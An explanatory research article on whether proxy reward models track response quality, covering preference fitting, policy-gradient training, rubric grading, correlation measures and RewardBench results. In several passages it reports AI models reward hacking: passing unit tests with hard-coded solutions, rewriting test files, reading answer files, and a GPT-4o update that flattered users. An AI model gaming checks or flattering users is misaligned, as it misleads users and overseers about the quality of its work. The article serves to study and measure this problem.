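# Whether proxy reward models track task quality, and how reward hacking appears after reinforcement learning

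## What are a proxy reward, task quality and reward hacking?

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for something harder to measure. For large language models, that is the quality of a response, such as whether an explanation is correct and clear or whether a program does what its user needs. People cannot read and judge every response a model produces during training, so developers build an automatic score and train the model to score highly. They use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. This works as long as high-scoring responses are also good. When a model gets a high score by some means other than a good response, this is usually called reward hacking.

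### From comparisons to a score

In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert uses the example prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". Response A explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B attributes the colour to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator reads both and picks A.

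One such choice gives little information, so developers collect many. OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the pattern. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

The researchers then fitted a reward model to the pairs. This is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and the aim is for the response people preferred to get the higher number. The link between numbers and choices comes from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

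$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $r(x,A)$ is the score of response A to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. If A leads by one point, about 73% of judgements should favour A, and if it leads by two points, about 88% should. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 imply the same preference as scores of 102 and 101. A reward model's output therefore has no natural zero and can't be read as a mark out of ten. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability that the formula gives to the choices people actually made. Lambert calls the formula only a useful approximation. One simplification is that it gives each response a single score, though two readers may want quite different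 things from an answer.

### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning treats the language model being trained as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. The base policy is that model before reinforcement learning.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the language model. The base policy writes n responses to the sky prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In *RewardBench 2*, a test suite for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) list this kind of selection among the standard uses of such models, along with filtering data and reinforcement learning.

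Policy gradient methods change the language model's parameters. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the method updates the parameters, repeating this for thousands of batches or more. In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes each update as the product of the direction to move the parameters to make the response more likely and a number for how good the response was. If the number is positive, the response becomes more likely, and if it is negative, the response becomes less likely.

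"How good" here means better or worse than average, and the methods differ mainly in where they get the average. PPO, the method behind InstructGPT, trains an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect. RLOO uses the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt. GRPO, which is popular for training models to reason, also compares responses to the same prompt, and divides by how spread out their scores are:

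$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, and $A_i$ is called the response's advantage.

Suppose the policy writes four answers about the sky, and they score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the values of $A_i$ are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO pushes the policy towards the best-scoring answer and away from the worst. The calculation uses only the scores, so if the top answer won because it was padded and confident in tone, the policy moves towards padding and a confident tone.

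A standard way to limit overoptimisation of the reward model is to penalise KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over responses the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability after training to its probability before. It is zero if nothing has changed. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it from the reward for this purpose, so moving away from the base policy increased the total only if the reward model's score rose by more than the penalty. The reasoning is that a reward model learns from responses much like the base policy's, so its scores are less reliable on text unlike that data. Lambert notes that KL penalties became less common as developers turned to training on automatically checkable problems, and that many now switch them off.

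This matters because training on a proxy works well. The InstructGPT contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Reward models, rubrics and automatic checks

A reward model can only be as good as the judgements it is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the choices of the others 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate of human agreement, but the score still contradicts the person who judged in about three comparisons in ten. Many errors follow a pattern, which makes them more harmful than random errors, since those tend to cancel out. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point to features such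 as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, which reliably won approval from annotators and which a policy can produce without improving the substance.

Developers can also skip the fitting and have an existing language model do the grading, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This has become a common way to train on open-ended questions in fields such as medicine. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual recipe. Each criterion has a weight $w_k$, negative if it describes a fault. The grading model decides whether the criterion holds for the response ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

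$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1.

An invented rubric for the sky prompt shows how this can go wrong. It gives 5 points for naming scattering as the cause, 3 for stating that shorter wavelengths scatter more, and −2 for any false statement. Response A meets both positive criteria and contains nothing false, so it scores 1. Response B earns only the credit for avoiding falsehood, so it scores 0.2. But a careless grading model might accept "the way light interacts with the atmosphere" as a mention of scattering and give B 0.7. A better grading model would avoid that error, but it would not fix a flaw in the rubric itself. The prompt asked for one sentence, yet no criterion covers length, so a correct five-paragraph essay would also score 1.

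Mahmoud and colleagues base their study on this distinction between mistakes in applying a rubric and gaps in the rubric itself. The number of mistakes depends heavily on the grader. They compared candidate grading models with the majority vote of three stronger models. The best candidate agreed with the majority on about 93% of criteria, while the worst agreed on 62% to 68%, mostly because it gave credit too freely.

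When an answer is either right or wrong, a program can check it by comparing the final number with an answer key or by running the model's code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives expected outputs. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats such a check as a rubric with a single criterion. Unlike a grading model, the check has no preferences to exploit, but it covers only a narrow part of what the task requires. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions language models that passed unit tests with hard-coded solutions when the task called for general, correct code.

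How much this narrowness matters depends on what people want from the response. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that in mathematics, matching the answer key is nearly the same as meeting the real objective. That holds if people want only the answer. If someone will read and rely on the working, the match is not enough because, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) objects, a right-or-wrong check on the final answer gives no information about the quality of the reasoning.

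### The true reward and the gold grader

The true reward is the quality people actually want. Training uses a proxy because people usually can't measure the true reward in full. For the same reason, researchers who study proxies need another stand-in for the true reward, called the gold grader. It is a better source of judgement than the proxy, and researchers keep it out of training and use it only to check the results.

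Even human raters measure task quality only indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors did not write the prompts and may have misread what the users intended. Human judgement is also expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different companies. The panel agreed with human graders in medicine and science about as well as such graders agree with each other, but Mahmoud and colleagues still describe it as "a stronger reference, not ground truth".

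The true reward and the gold grader are the same only in artificial tasks. *Countdown-Code*, for example, describes an arithmetic puzzle in which a program can check exactly whether the solution is right, while the reward depends on a separate test file that the model can edit.

If the proxy's score rises while the gold grader's score falls, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, that is a good sign, but a less certain one, because the policy may have found outputs that both graders score highly but that help no one. This risk is greatest when the gold grader and the proxy are similar models with similar weaknesses, which is one reason Mahmoud and colleagues draw their panel from several model families.

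### Overoptimisation, reward hacking and ordinary failure

Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues present it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The term describes a trend over the course of optimisation, whether by training or by best-of-n sampling.

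Reward hacking refers to how a score was obtained, and researchers define it differently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer to have the two rooms clean. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it can reverse the true ranking of two policies in this way, and they prove that nearly every proxy is hackable. If policies can act partly at random, the only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and proxies that give every policy the same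 score. Hackability therefore doesn't predict which proxies will fail in practice, because that depends on whether training leads to the policies that the proxy misranks.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a stricter condition. They count reward hacking only when the proxy initially correlated with the true reward and optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Countdown-Code* applies the term to single responses that pass the tests with a wrong solution. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term most loosely. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) covers any way in which a model "cheats" for a score, including failed attempts. In one coding task, the agent often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because it thought training had probably instilled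 the habit, but conceded that the label was debatable.

A model can be reward hacking under one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose a coding model's work improves on average after training, but the model rewrites the tests in one run out of fifty. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this is not reward hacking, because average quality rose. *Countdown-Code* would count each run with rewritten tests as reward hacking. A developer needs the average to decide whether the training was worthwhile, but a better average does not help a user who receives a program from one of those runs. The term is now commonly used in the broader sense of gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended task, or that harm it.

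Many bad results are neither overoptimisation nor reward hacking. If the proxy reward never rises, training has failed. If it rises on the training prompts but drops on new ones, the model has overfitted, meaning it has memorised its examples. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of the same course that in overoptimisation the proxy's score improves on new prompts as well, and the fault lies in what the score measures. Laidlaw and colleagues add that a mediocre outcome is not in itself a hack, and neither is the predictable damage from a reward that was never related to the goal. Some cases are hard to classify. METR left one task out of some of its figures because the models kept using forbidden operations, and the evaluators could not tell whether this was a learned trick for raising the score or whether the models had lost track of the instructions.

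Anyone who trains on a proxy therefore needs to know whether it tracks quality and how to tell if it stops doing so. The second can be hard even for a leading developer. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it three days later because the model endorsed almost anything users told it. According to Lambert's account of the company's review, a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards in training. Benchmark results were good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt off", but OpenAI had no test that tracked flattery.

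## How is the agreement between a proxy reward and task quality measured?

Researchers measure agreement by collecting pairs of scores, one from the proxy and one from the gold grader, and calculating how closely the two rise and fall together. Each pair may describe a single response, a model partway through training, or a whole reward model. Researchers call the result a correlation in all three cases, but one of these correlations can be high while another is near zero.

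### Responses, checkpoints and reward models

Before any training, researchers can sample responses from one policy, score each with the proxy and a measure of task quality, and correlate the two sets of scores. The correlation helps show whether the proxy can pick out that policy's better responses. *ARCHER* (2026), which describes a method for teaching small models to reason, correlates each part of its reward with a label of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

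A correlation across checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy from a single training run, compares each checkpoint's average proxy reward with its average gold score. It is a poor way to tell whether quality rose as training raised the reward. Suppose the proxy reward rises by one point at each of ten checkpoints, while the gold score climbs steadily from 1 to 8 and then drops to 7 and 6. The correlation is about 0.91, although the last two stretches of training made the model worse. It is better to look at the gold score itself. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained directly on a weak grader's scores as a baseline. They checked the policy with a stronger grader every 50 to 100 steps and stopped training once that grader's score began to fall. Researchers can also recompute the correlation across responses at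 each checkpoint and treat a drop as a warning sign.

Comparing training rewards across runs is even riskier, because a model can earn more reward when its training problems are easier. In *CircuitLens* (2026), the runs differed in which maths problems the model trained on. The selection with the lowest training reward, 0.265, led to the highest score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Across all the runs, the correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18.

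A correlation across reward models helps a developer choose which of several reward models to train with. Each data point pairs a reward model's test score with the quality of the policy trained with it, and the correlation shows how well the scores predict that quality. Every data point requires at least one training run, so samples are small. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used ten reward models, and Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17.

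The same confusion arose years earlier in machine translation. BLEU, an automatic score based on word overlap with a human translation, had a correlation above 0.9 with human ratings when each data point was a whole translation system, which made it useful for ranking systems. When each data point was a single sentence, the correlation was below 0.5, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), so BLEU was a bad way to judge sentences.

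### Ranking accuracy and three correlation coefficients

The most common measure for reward models is ranking accuracy. Take a set $\mathcal{S}$ of examples, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and $K$ rejected responses $y_1^-, \dots, y_K^-$. Shang and colleagues define the accuracy of a proxy $r_P$ as

$$\text{Acc}(r_P) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_k r_P(x, y_k^-) < r_P(x, y^+)\right]$$

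The bracket equals 1 if the preferred response beats every rejected one and 0 otherwise. With one rejected response, random scores give 50%; with three, as in most of RewardBench 2, they give 25%, so accuracies from different tests are not comparable. The measure requires only choices, which people find easier to give than numerical scores. But it counts small and large mistakes equally, and it depends heavily on how hard the comparisons are.

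Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect with GPT-5 as the judge. On pairs of responses from models of similar quality, the judge scored the better response higher 67.6% of the time. Adding responses from a model instructed to be unhelpful raised the figure to 88.2%, with no change to the judge. Even the 67.6% figure overstates the judge's accuracy because it excludes ties. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two-thirds of the pairs were tied. Counting each tie as half right lowers the accuracy to 55.2%.

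If the gold grader gives numbers, researchers can calculate a correlation. Pearson's coefficient compares the deviations of the proxy scores $p_i$ and gold scores $g_i$ from their means:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})(g_i - \bar{g})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar{g})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points on a plot of proxy reward against task quality lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear trend. A few extreme points can largely determine its value. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that one automatic measure of translation quality had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 when two unusually bad systems were removed. Outliers can also hide agreement. For Gujarati–English, removing one system changed the same measure's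 correlation with human ratings from −0.57 to 0.82.

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks, it equals

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so an extreme score counts only as first or last place. But swapping two nearly equal items lowers the correlation as much as swapping two neighbours in the ranking with very different scores. The organisers of the main machine translation competition replaced Spearman with Pearson in 2014, and Mathur and colleagues note that many of the systems had very similar scores.

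Kendall's coefficient is the number of item pairs that two graders order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, a coefficient of 0.5 means that the graders agree on 75% of pairs. The coefficient ignores the size of the differences between scores, which can produce odd results. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared automatic measures and two repeat rounds of human ratings against an original set of human ratings. For English–German, the repeat rounds ranked fifth and eighth, behind several automatic measures, under a variant of Kendall's coefficient that gives credit for correctly predicted ties. They ranked first and second under a Pearson-based statistic, which takes the size of differences into account.

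The choice of coefficient alone can make agreement look strong or weak. In Wen and colleagues' PPO experiments, the correlation between test accuracy and policy performance was 0.64 by Pearson, 0.61 by Spearman and 0.47 by Kendall. The gap is far larger in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which reports how well its ranking of reward models matches their ranking in best-of-n sampling. The match is 0.92 by NDCG, a measure from search-engine research that gives most weight to the top places, but 0.26 by Spearman. NDCG does not fall to zero for an uninformative ranking, and a rival test with a Spearman coefficient of 0.09 still had an NDCG of 0.66.

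### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A correlation across responses has a further trap. Consider two prompts with two responses each:

| Prompt | Response | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 2 | 0.9 |
| Easy | B | 3 | 0.8 |
| Hard | C | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hard | D | 1 | 0.1 |

Pooling all four responses gives a mean proxy score of 1.5 and a mean quality of 0.5. The products of the deviations add up to 1.3, and dividing by $\sqrt{5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.58$ gives a correlation of about 0.82. Yet on each prompt the proxy scores the worse response higher, so the correlation within each prompt is −1. The pooled correlation is positive because proxy scores and quality are both higher on the easier prompt. This difference between prompts contributes 1.4 to the total of 1.3, and the differences within prompts contribute −0.1. The pooled Spearman and Kendall coefficients are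 also positive, at 0.6 and 0.33. Ranking accuracy exposes the problem because it compares only responses to the same prompt, and here it is zero.

GRPO also compares responses within each prompt, so it makes the worse response more likely. On the easy prompt, the mean proxy score is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so A gets an advantage of −1 and B gets +1. The update makes B more likely, though A is better. On the hard prompt, it favours D over C in the same way. Subtracting each prompt's mean removes the difference between prompts, which is the only thing the proxy got right. That difference could not have helped training anyway, because the policy cannot choose which prompts it receives. If the policy starts by writing each prompt's two responses equally often, its average quality is 0.5, and training to the end lowers it to 0.45. RLOO would push in the same direction, and so would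 PPO if its estimate of the expected reward for each prompt is accurate.

Ye and Benton derive the general rule. They suppose that one small training step changes each response's probability in proportion to its current probability and its advantage under the proxy, $A_{\text{proxy}}$. Multiplying these changes by the gold scores and adding them up gives the change in the average gold score:

$$\Delta J_{\text{gold}} \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[R_{\text{gold}}(x,y)\, A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\right]$$

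Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\pi$ is the policy. Advantages average zero on each prompt, so adding a constant to all the gold scores for one prompt changes nothing. Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the result. Ye and Benton therefore calculate a Pearson correlation between the two graders' advantages on each prompt and average it over prompts:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{gold}}\,A_{\text{proxy}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{gold}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{proxy}} \mid x]}\right]$$

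The derivation is a simplification, because making one response more likely in a real network also affects similar responses. The average also gives every prompt equal weight, although the choice of response matters little when all the responses to a prompt are about equally good.

Real graders show the same pattern in a milder form. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, with four responses to each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 when pooled across prompts, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Using GPT-5 to choose the best of the four responses gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. Five other judges, including the newer GPT-5.2, varied widely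 in quality, but all had a higher correlation pooled than within prompts. GPT-5.2 had the highest of both, at 0.87 and 0.70.

Dilanni and Deutsch give a more extreme case from translation. One of the measures they examined scores a translation using only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of the same sentence the same score, and its correlation within sentences is exactly zero. When sentences are pooled, its correlation is 0.26, higher than BLEU's 0.15, because the measure has learned which sentences are hard to translate.

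A pooled correlation can still be the right measure for other purposes. Landesberg points out, for example, that a developer comparing the average quality of whole models cares about overall levels. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n sampling or policy gradient training, but it takes more data to estimate. With two responses to a prompt, Pearson's coefficient can only be 1, −1 or undefined, so researchers need more responses per prompt, many prompts, or preferably both. Ye and Benton, who drew 16 responses per prompt, found that a clean estimate took on the order of 1,000 graded responses. Dilanni and Deutsch suggest pooling the differences between scores within each group, which removes the differences between prompts without relying on a separate coefficient for each small group.

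### Small samples and similar reward models

For a correlation across reward models, the greatest difficulty is the number of data points. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty uses Fisher's transformation of the correlation:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Converting the two ends back gives an approximate 95% interval for $r$. A correlation of 0.4 from 13 reward models has $z \approx 0.42$ and a margin of 0.62, so the interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.78. This range is wide enough that the test could be useless or a good guide. A correlation of 0.4 needs about 25 reward models for the interval to exclude zero. Shang and colleagues trained three times with each of their 13 reward models, which makes each data point steadier but doesn't add data points. Wen and colleagues used each of their ten reward models in turn as the gold grader for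 the other nine. This produces 90 pairs, but they carry much less information than 90 independent pairs would because they share the same ten models.

When a correlation is calculated from only a few data points, the choice of which to include can determine the result. In *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) tested whether raising a model's confidence in the worked examples in its prompt also raised its accuracy, with one data point for each of 12 tasks. For the model Qwen3-4B, the correlation was statistically significant only after they excluded two tasks. They gave reasons for the exclusions, including that accuracy on one of the tasks was already perfect, but only after seeing the data.

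The range of reward models in the sample matters as well. Suppose test scores and policy quality have a correlation of $r$ over a wide range of reward models, and a researcher then keeps only the good ones, so that the standard deviation of test scores shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was. If the underlying relationship and the random scatter around it stay the same, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

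Shrinking the spread to a third lowers a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.41. The test is just as good as before, but the differences it has to detect are smaller and the noise is unchanged.

Many studies compare reward models whose scores fall in a narrow range. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and policy performance, but the accuracies all lay between about 73% and 76%. Malik and colleagues list eight strong reward models that scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2. The policies trained with these models using PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest RewardBench 2 score. The correlation works out to about −0.22, but its interval, from −0.80 to 0.57, is too wide to conclude that a better RewardBench 2 score does harm.

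Low correlations of this kind matter because developers usually have to choose between good candidates. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, argue that researchers should measure agreement on the small differences they meet in practice. When they did so for ROUGE, a standard automatic score for summaries, its correlation with human judgement was close to zero. Mathur and colleagues caution against reading much into results from small groups of similar systems. In German–English translation, BLEU agreed perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 on the top four, a group that differs by only one system.

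### Choosing a gold grader

All these figures depend on the gold grader, and every practical grader is imperfect. Random errors in the grader's scores lower the measured correlation. Biases it shares with the proxy are more dangerous because they inflate the correlation.

Human votes come closest to measuring what developers want, at least when the voters are the intended users, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Reward models can learn a preference for length or formatting from these votes, as Lai and colleagues warn, so a model may agree with new votes partly because it has learned the same preference. Experts who check each response carefully would give better judgments but cost more.

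Answer keys and unit tests cost almost nothing per response, but they cover only part of a task. Checks in mathematics can also misread the answer, as Shang and colleagues note. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a study of model judges, the checking software could not extract a final answer from 31.9% of the responses to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A researcher who marked all of these as wrong would partly be measuring formatting.

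Once trained, a larger reward model can score any number of responses at little cost, and it gives numbers instead of choices, so it is convenient for experiments that need a gold score at every stage of training. But a gold reward model often resembles the proxies. Wen and colleagues built all ten of their reward models from the same language model and varied only how many training labels they flipped, so the proxy and gold models shared any blind spot of that language model. In such an experiment, the proxy may agree with the gold model more than it would with people. Shang and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their comparison with a second gold reward model and with a GPT model as judge, and found similar trends.

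A judge from another model family is less likely to share the proxy's quirks. It costs more per response than a reward model, especially if it reasons at length, but far less than an expert. Its scores are also noisy. When Ye and Benton asked Claude Opus 4.1 to grade the same story repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If the true quality of stories on one prompt had the same standard deviation, even a perfect proxy would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with a single score. Averaging several scores reduces this noise but doesn't remove the judge's bias.

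Using a judge from a different model family does not guarantee independence either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had judges from several families grade the same 1,920 programs, with unit tests as the reference. Judges from different families overrated the programs they ranked highest. Whether a judge overrated or underrated programs depended on whether its instructions were strict or lenient. On the AIME problems with readable answers, the judge's scores exceeded actual correctness by 0.14 under strict instructions and 0.29 under lenient ones. Committing to a solution before grading helped every judge that could solve the problems, but it made the smallest judge, which could not solve them, less accurate.

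## Do reward models that score higher on tests train better models?

Reward models that score higher on tests usually pick better responses in best-of-n sampling. The scores are less useful for training. They separate bad reward models from adequate ones, but they have been a poor guide to which adequate one will train the best policy. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correlation with the trained policy's performance as one feature of a good test.

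Much of the research starts from the test suite *RewardBench* (2024), which evaluated over 80 reward models on chat, safety and reasoning prompts, each with one preferred and one rejected response. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, most of them new, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it.

### Choosing responses with best-of-n sampling

Wen and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment. They built ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels, and each took a turn as the gold grader. To test best-of-n sampling, they had a base policy generate 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 RewardBench prompts. The proxy reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the gold grader then scored that response.

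The researchers measured the outcome with what they call the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the base policy. The other two policies come from optimising against the proxy and against the gold grader, with identical settings. Suppose the base policy averages 2, optimising against the gold grader raises this to 6, and optimising against the proxy raises it to 5. The ratio is 3/4, so the proxy delivered three-quarters of the possible gain. If the proxy had lowered the average to 1, the ratio would be −1/4. A higher ratio is better, although the paper describes it as a measure of "policy regret", which should be low. The positive correlation that Wen and colleagues report between accuracy and regret therefore means that more accurate reward models gave better results.

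The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75. Picking the most accurate of the nine proxies also worked fairly well. The resulting policy had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank) of 0.63, compared with 1 for always ranking first and about 0.31 for picking a proxy at random.

Flipped labels make a reward model wrong at random, while the errors of real reward models often follow a pattern. Malik and colleagues tested a more realistic collection of 113 reward models, which differed in their base models, training data and settings. Each model chose among 16 responses to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 score and average result on these tests was 0.87. With so many reward models, the approximate 95% interval is narrow, from 0.82 to 0.91, but the true uncertainty is larger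 because many of the models were closely related.

This result depends on which model writes the responses. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early stage of an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. They also tried stronger models, including the finished Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Those models answered so many questions correctly that the reward model's choice of response mattered less, and results on different tests no longer correlated well with one another. For a developer with a strong policy, the correlation will probably be weaker than 0.87 on tests that the policy already does well on.

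### Training with PPO

Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with PPO and found a lower Spearman correlation, 0.61. This figure changed when they trained again with the same ten reward models to study the effect of the KL penalty. Without a penalty, as in the main experiment, the Spearman correlation was only 0.48, although the Pearson correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.70. With penalties of 0.05 and 0.10, the Spearman correlation was 0.67 and 0.63. Wen and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty makes training more stable and therefore more predictable. That is plausible, but the improvement is not much larger than the difference between the two sets of runs without a penalty.

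Malik and colleagues used PPO to train a policy with each of 17 reward models, always starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and had learned from preference data with prompts similar to those used in PPO. Eight of these are the strong ones whose policies finished within about a point of one another. The ninth scored only 49.8 on RewardBench 2, but its policy did just as well, at 60.2. Three other Tulu-based reward models were much worse, some because the researchers had deliberately trained them on reversed preferences. They scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1, and their policies averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 respectively. The last reward model scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was rating wrong answers above right ones, and training with it lowered the policy's average by 16 points.

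The remaining five reward models differed from the policy in their lineage or their training prompts. Their policies did worse than those of the nine, despite high test scores. The published scores allow a direct comparison between best-of-n sampling and PPO with the same reward models. They give these Pearson correlations with RewardBench 2:

| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-n | PPO |
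|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Matched to the policy | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Matched, without the three weak ones | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| All except the three weak ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |

The three weak reward models account for all of the positive correlation between test scores and PPO results. Without them, the matched reward models show no clear relationship between the two. In the last row the relationship is clearly negative, because the reward models with the highest test scores come from a different lineage. The best-of-n correlation also drops without the weak models, but it stays positive.

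The scores may have plateaued because an 8-billion-parameter model can't improve much further with this kind of training, even with a better reward model. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which was trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model, scored 60.3 on the same tests, about the same as the nine policies. Harder tests or a stronger policy might reveal differences between the reward models.

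### Reward models from a different lineage

Three of the 17 reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model. They had the highest RewardBench 2 scores, between 69.5 and 72.6, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the starting point of 54.1. Although their later training differed, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B were built from the same pretrained Llama model.

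Two Tulu-based reward models and one Llama-based one were trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The Llama-based model scored 69.5 on RewardBench 2, about ten points more than the other two, but the policy trained with it scored only 56.4, while the policies trained with the Tulu-based models scored 59.5 and 60.3.

When the Llama-based reward models chose among 16 responses from the same Tulu policy, they produced the best results of the 17 reward models, from 54.7 to 56.4, while no Tulu-based reward model got above 53.8. The problem arose only when the policy trained on their scores. Malik and colleagues repeated these training runs with a lower KL penalty, and the gap remained.

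They did not run the reverse experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy. If Llama-based reward models then did better than Tulu-based ones, a mismatch between policy and reward model would be the likely cause. If they did worse again, the problem would be the Llama-based reward models themselves. Three reward models and one policy are too few to establish a general rule about lineage, but the results show that a developer who trains with the top reward model from a leaderboard may gain very little.

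The prompts in the reward models' training data had a smaller effect. Two Tulu-based reward models were trained only on Skywork preference data, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO runs. Policies trained with these reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5, compared with about 60 for policies trained with Tulu-based reward models that used both Skywork and Tulu data.

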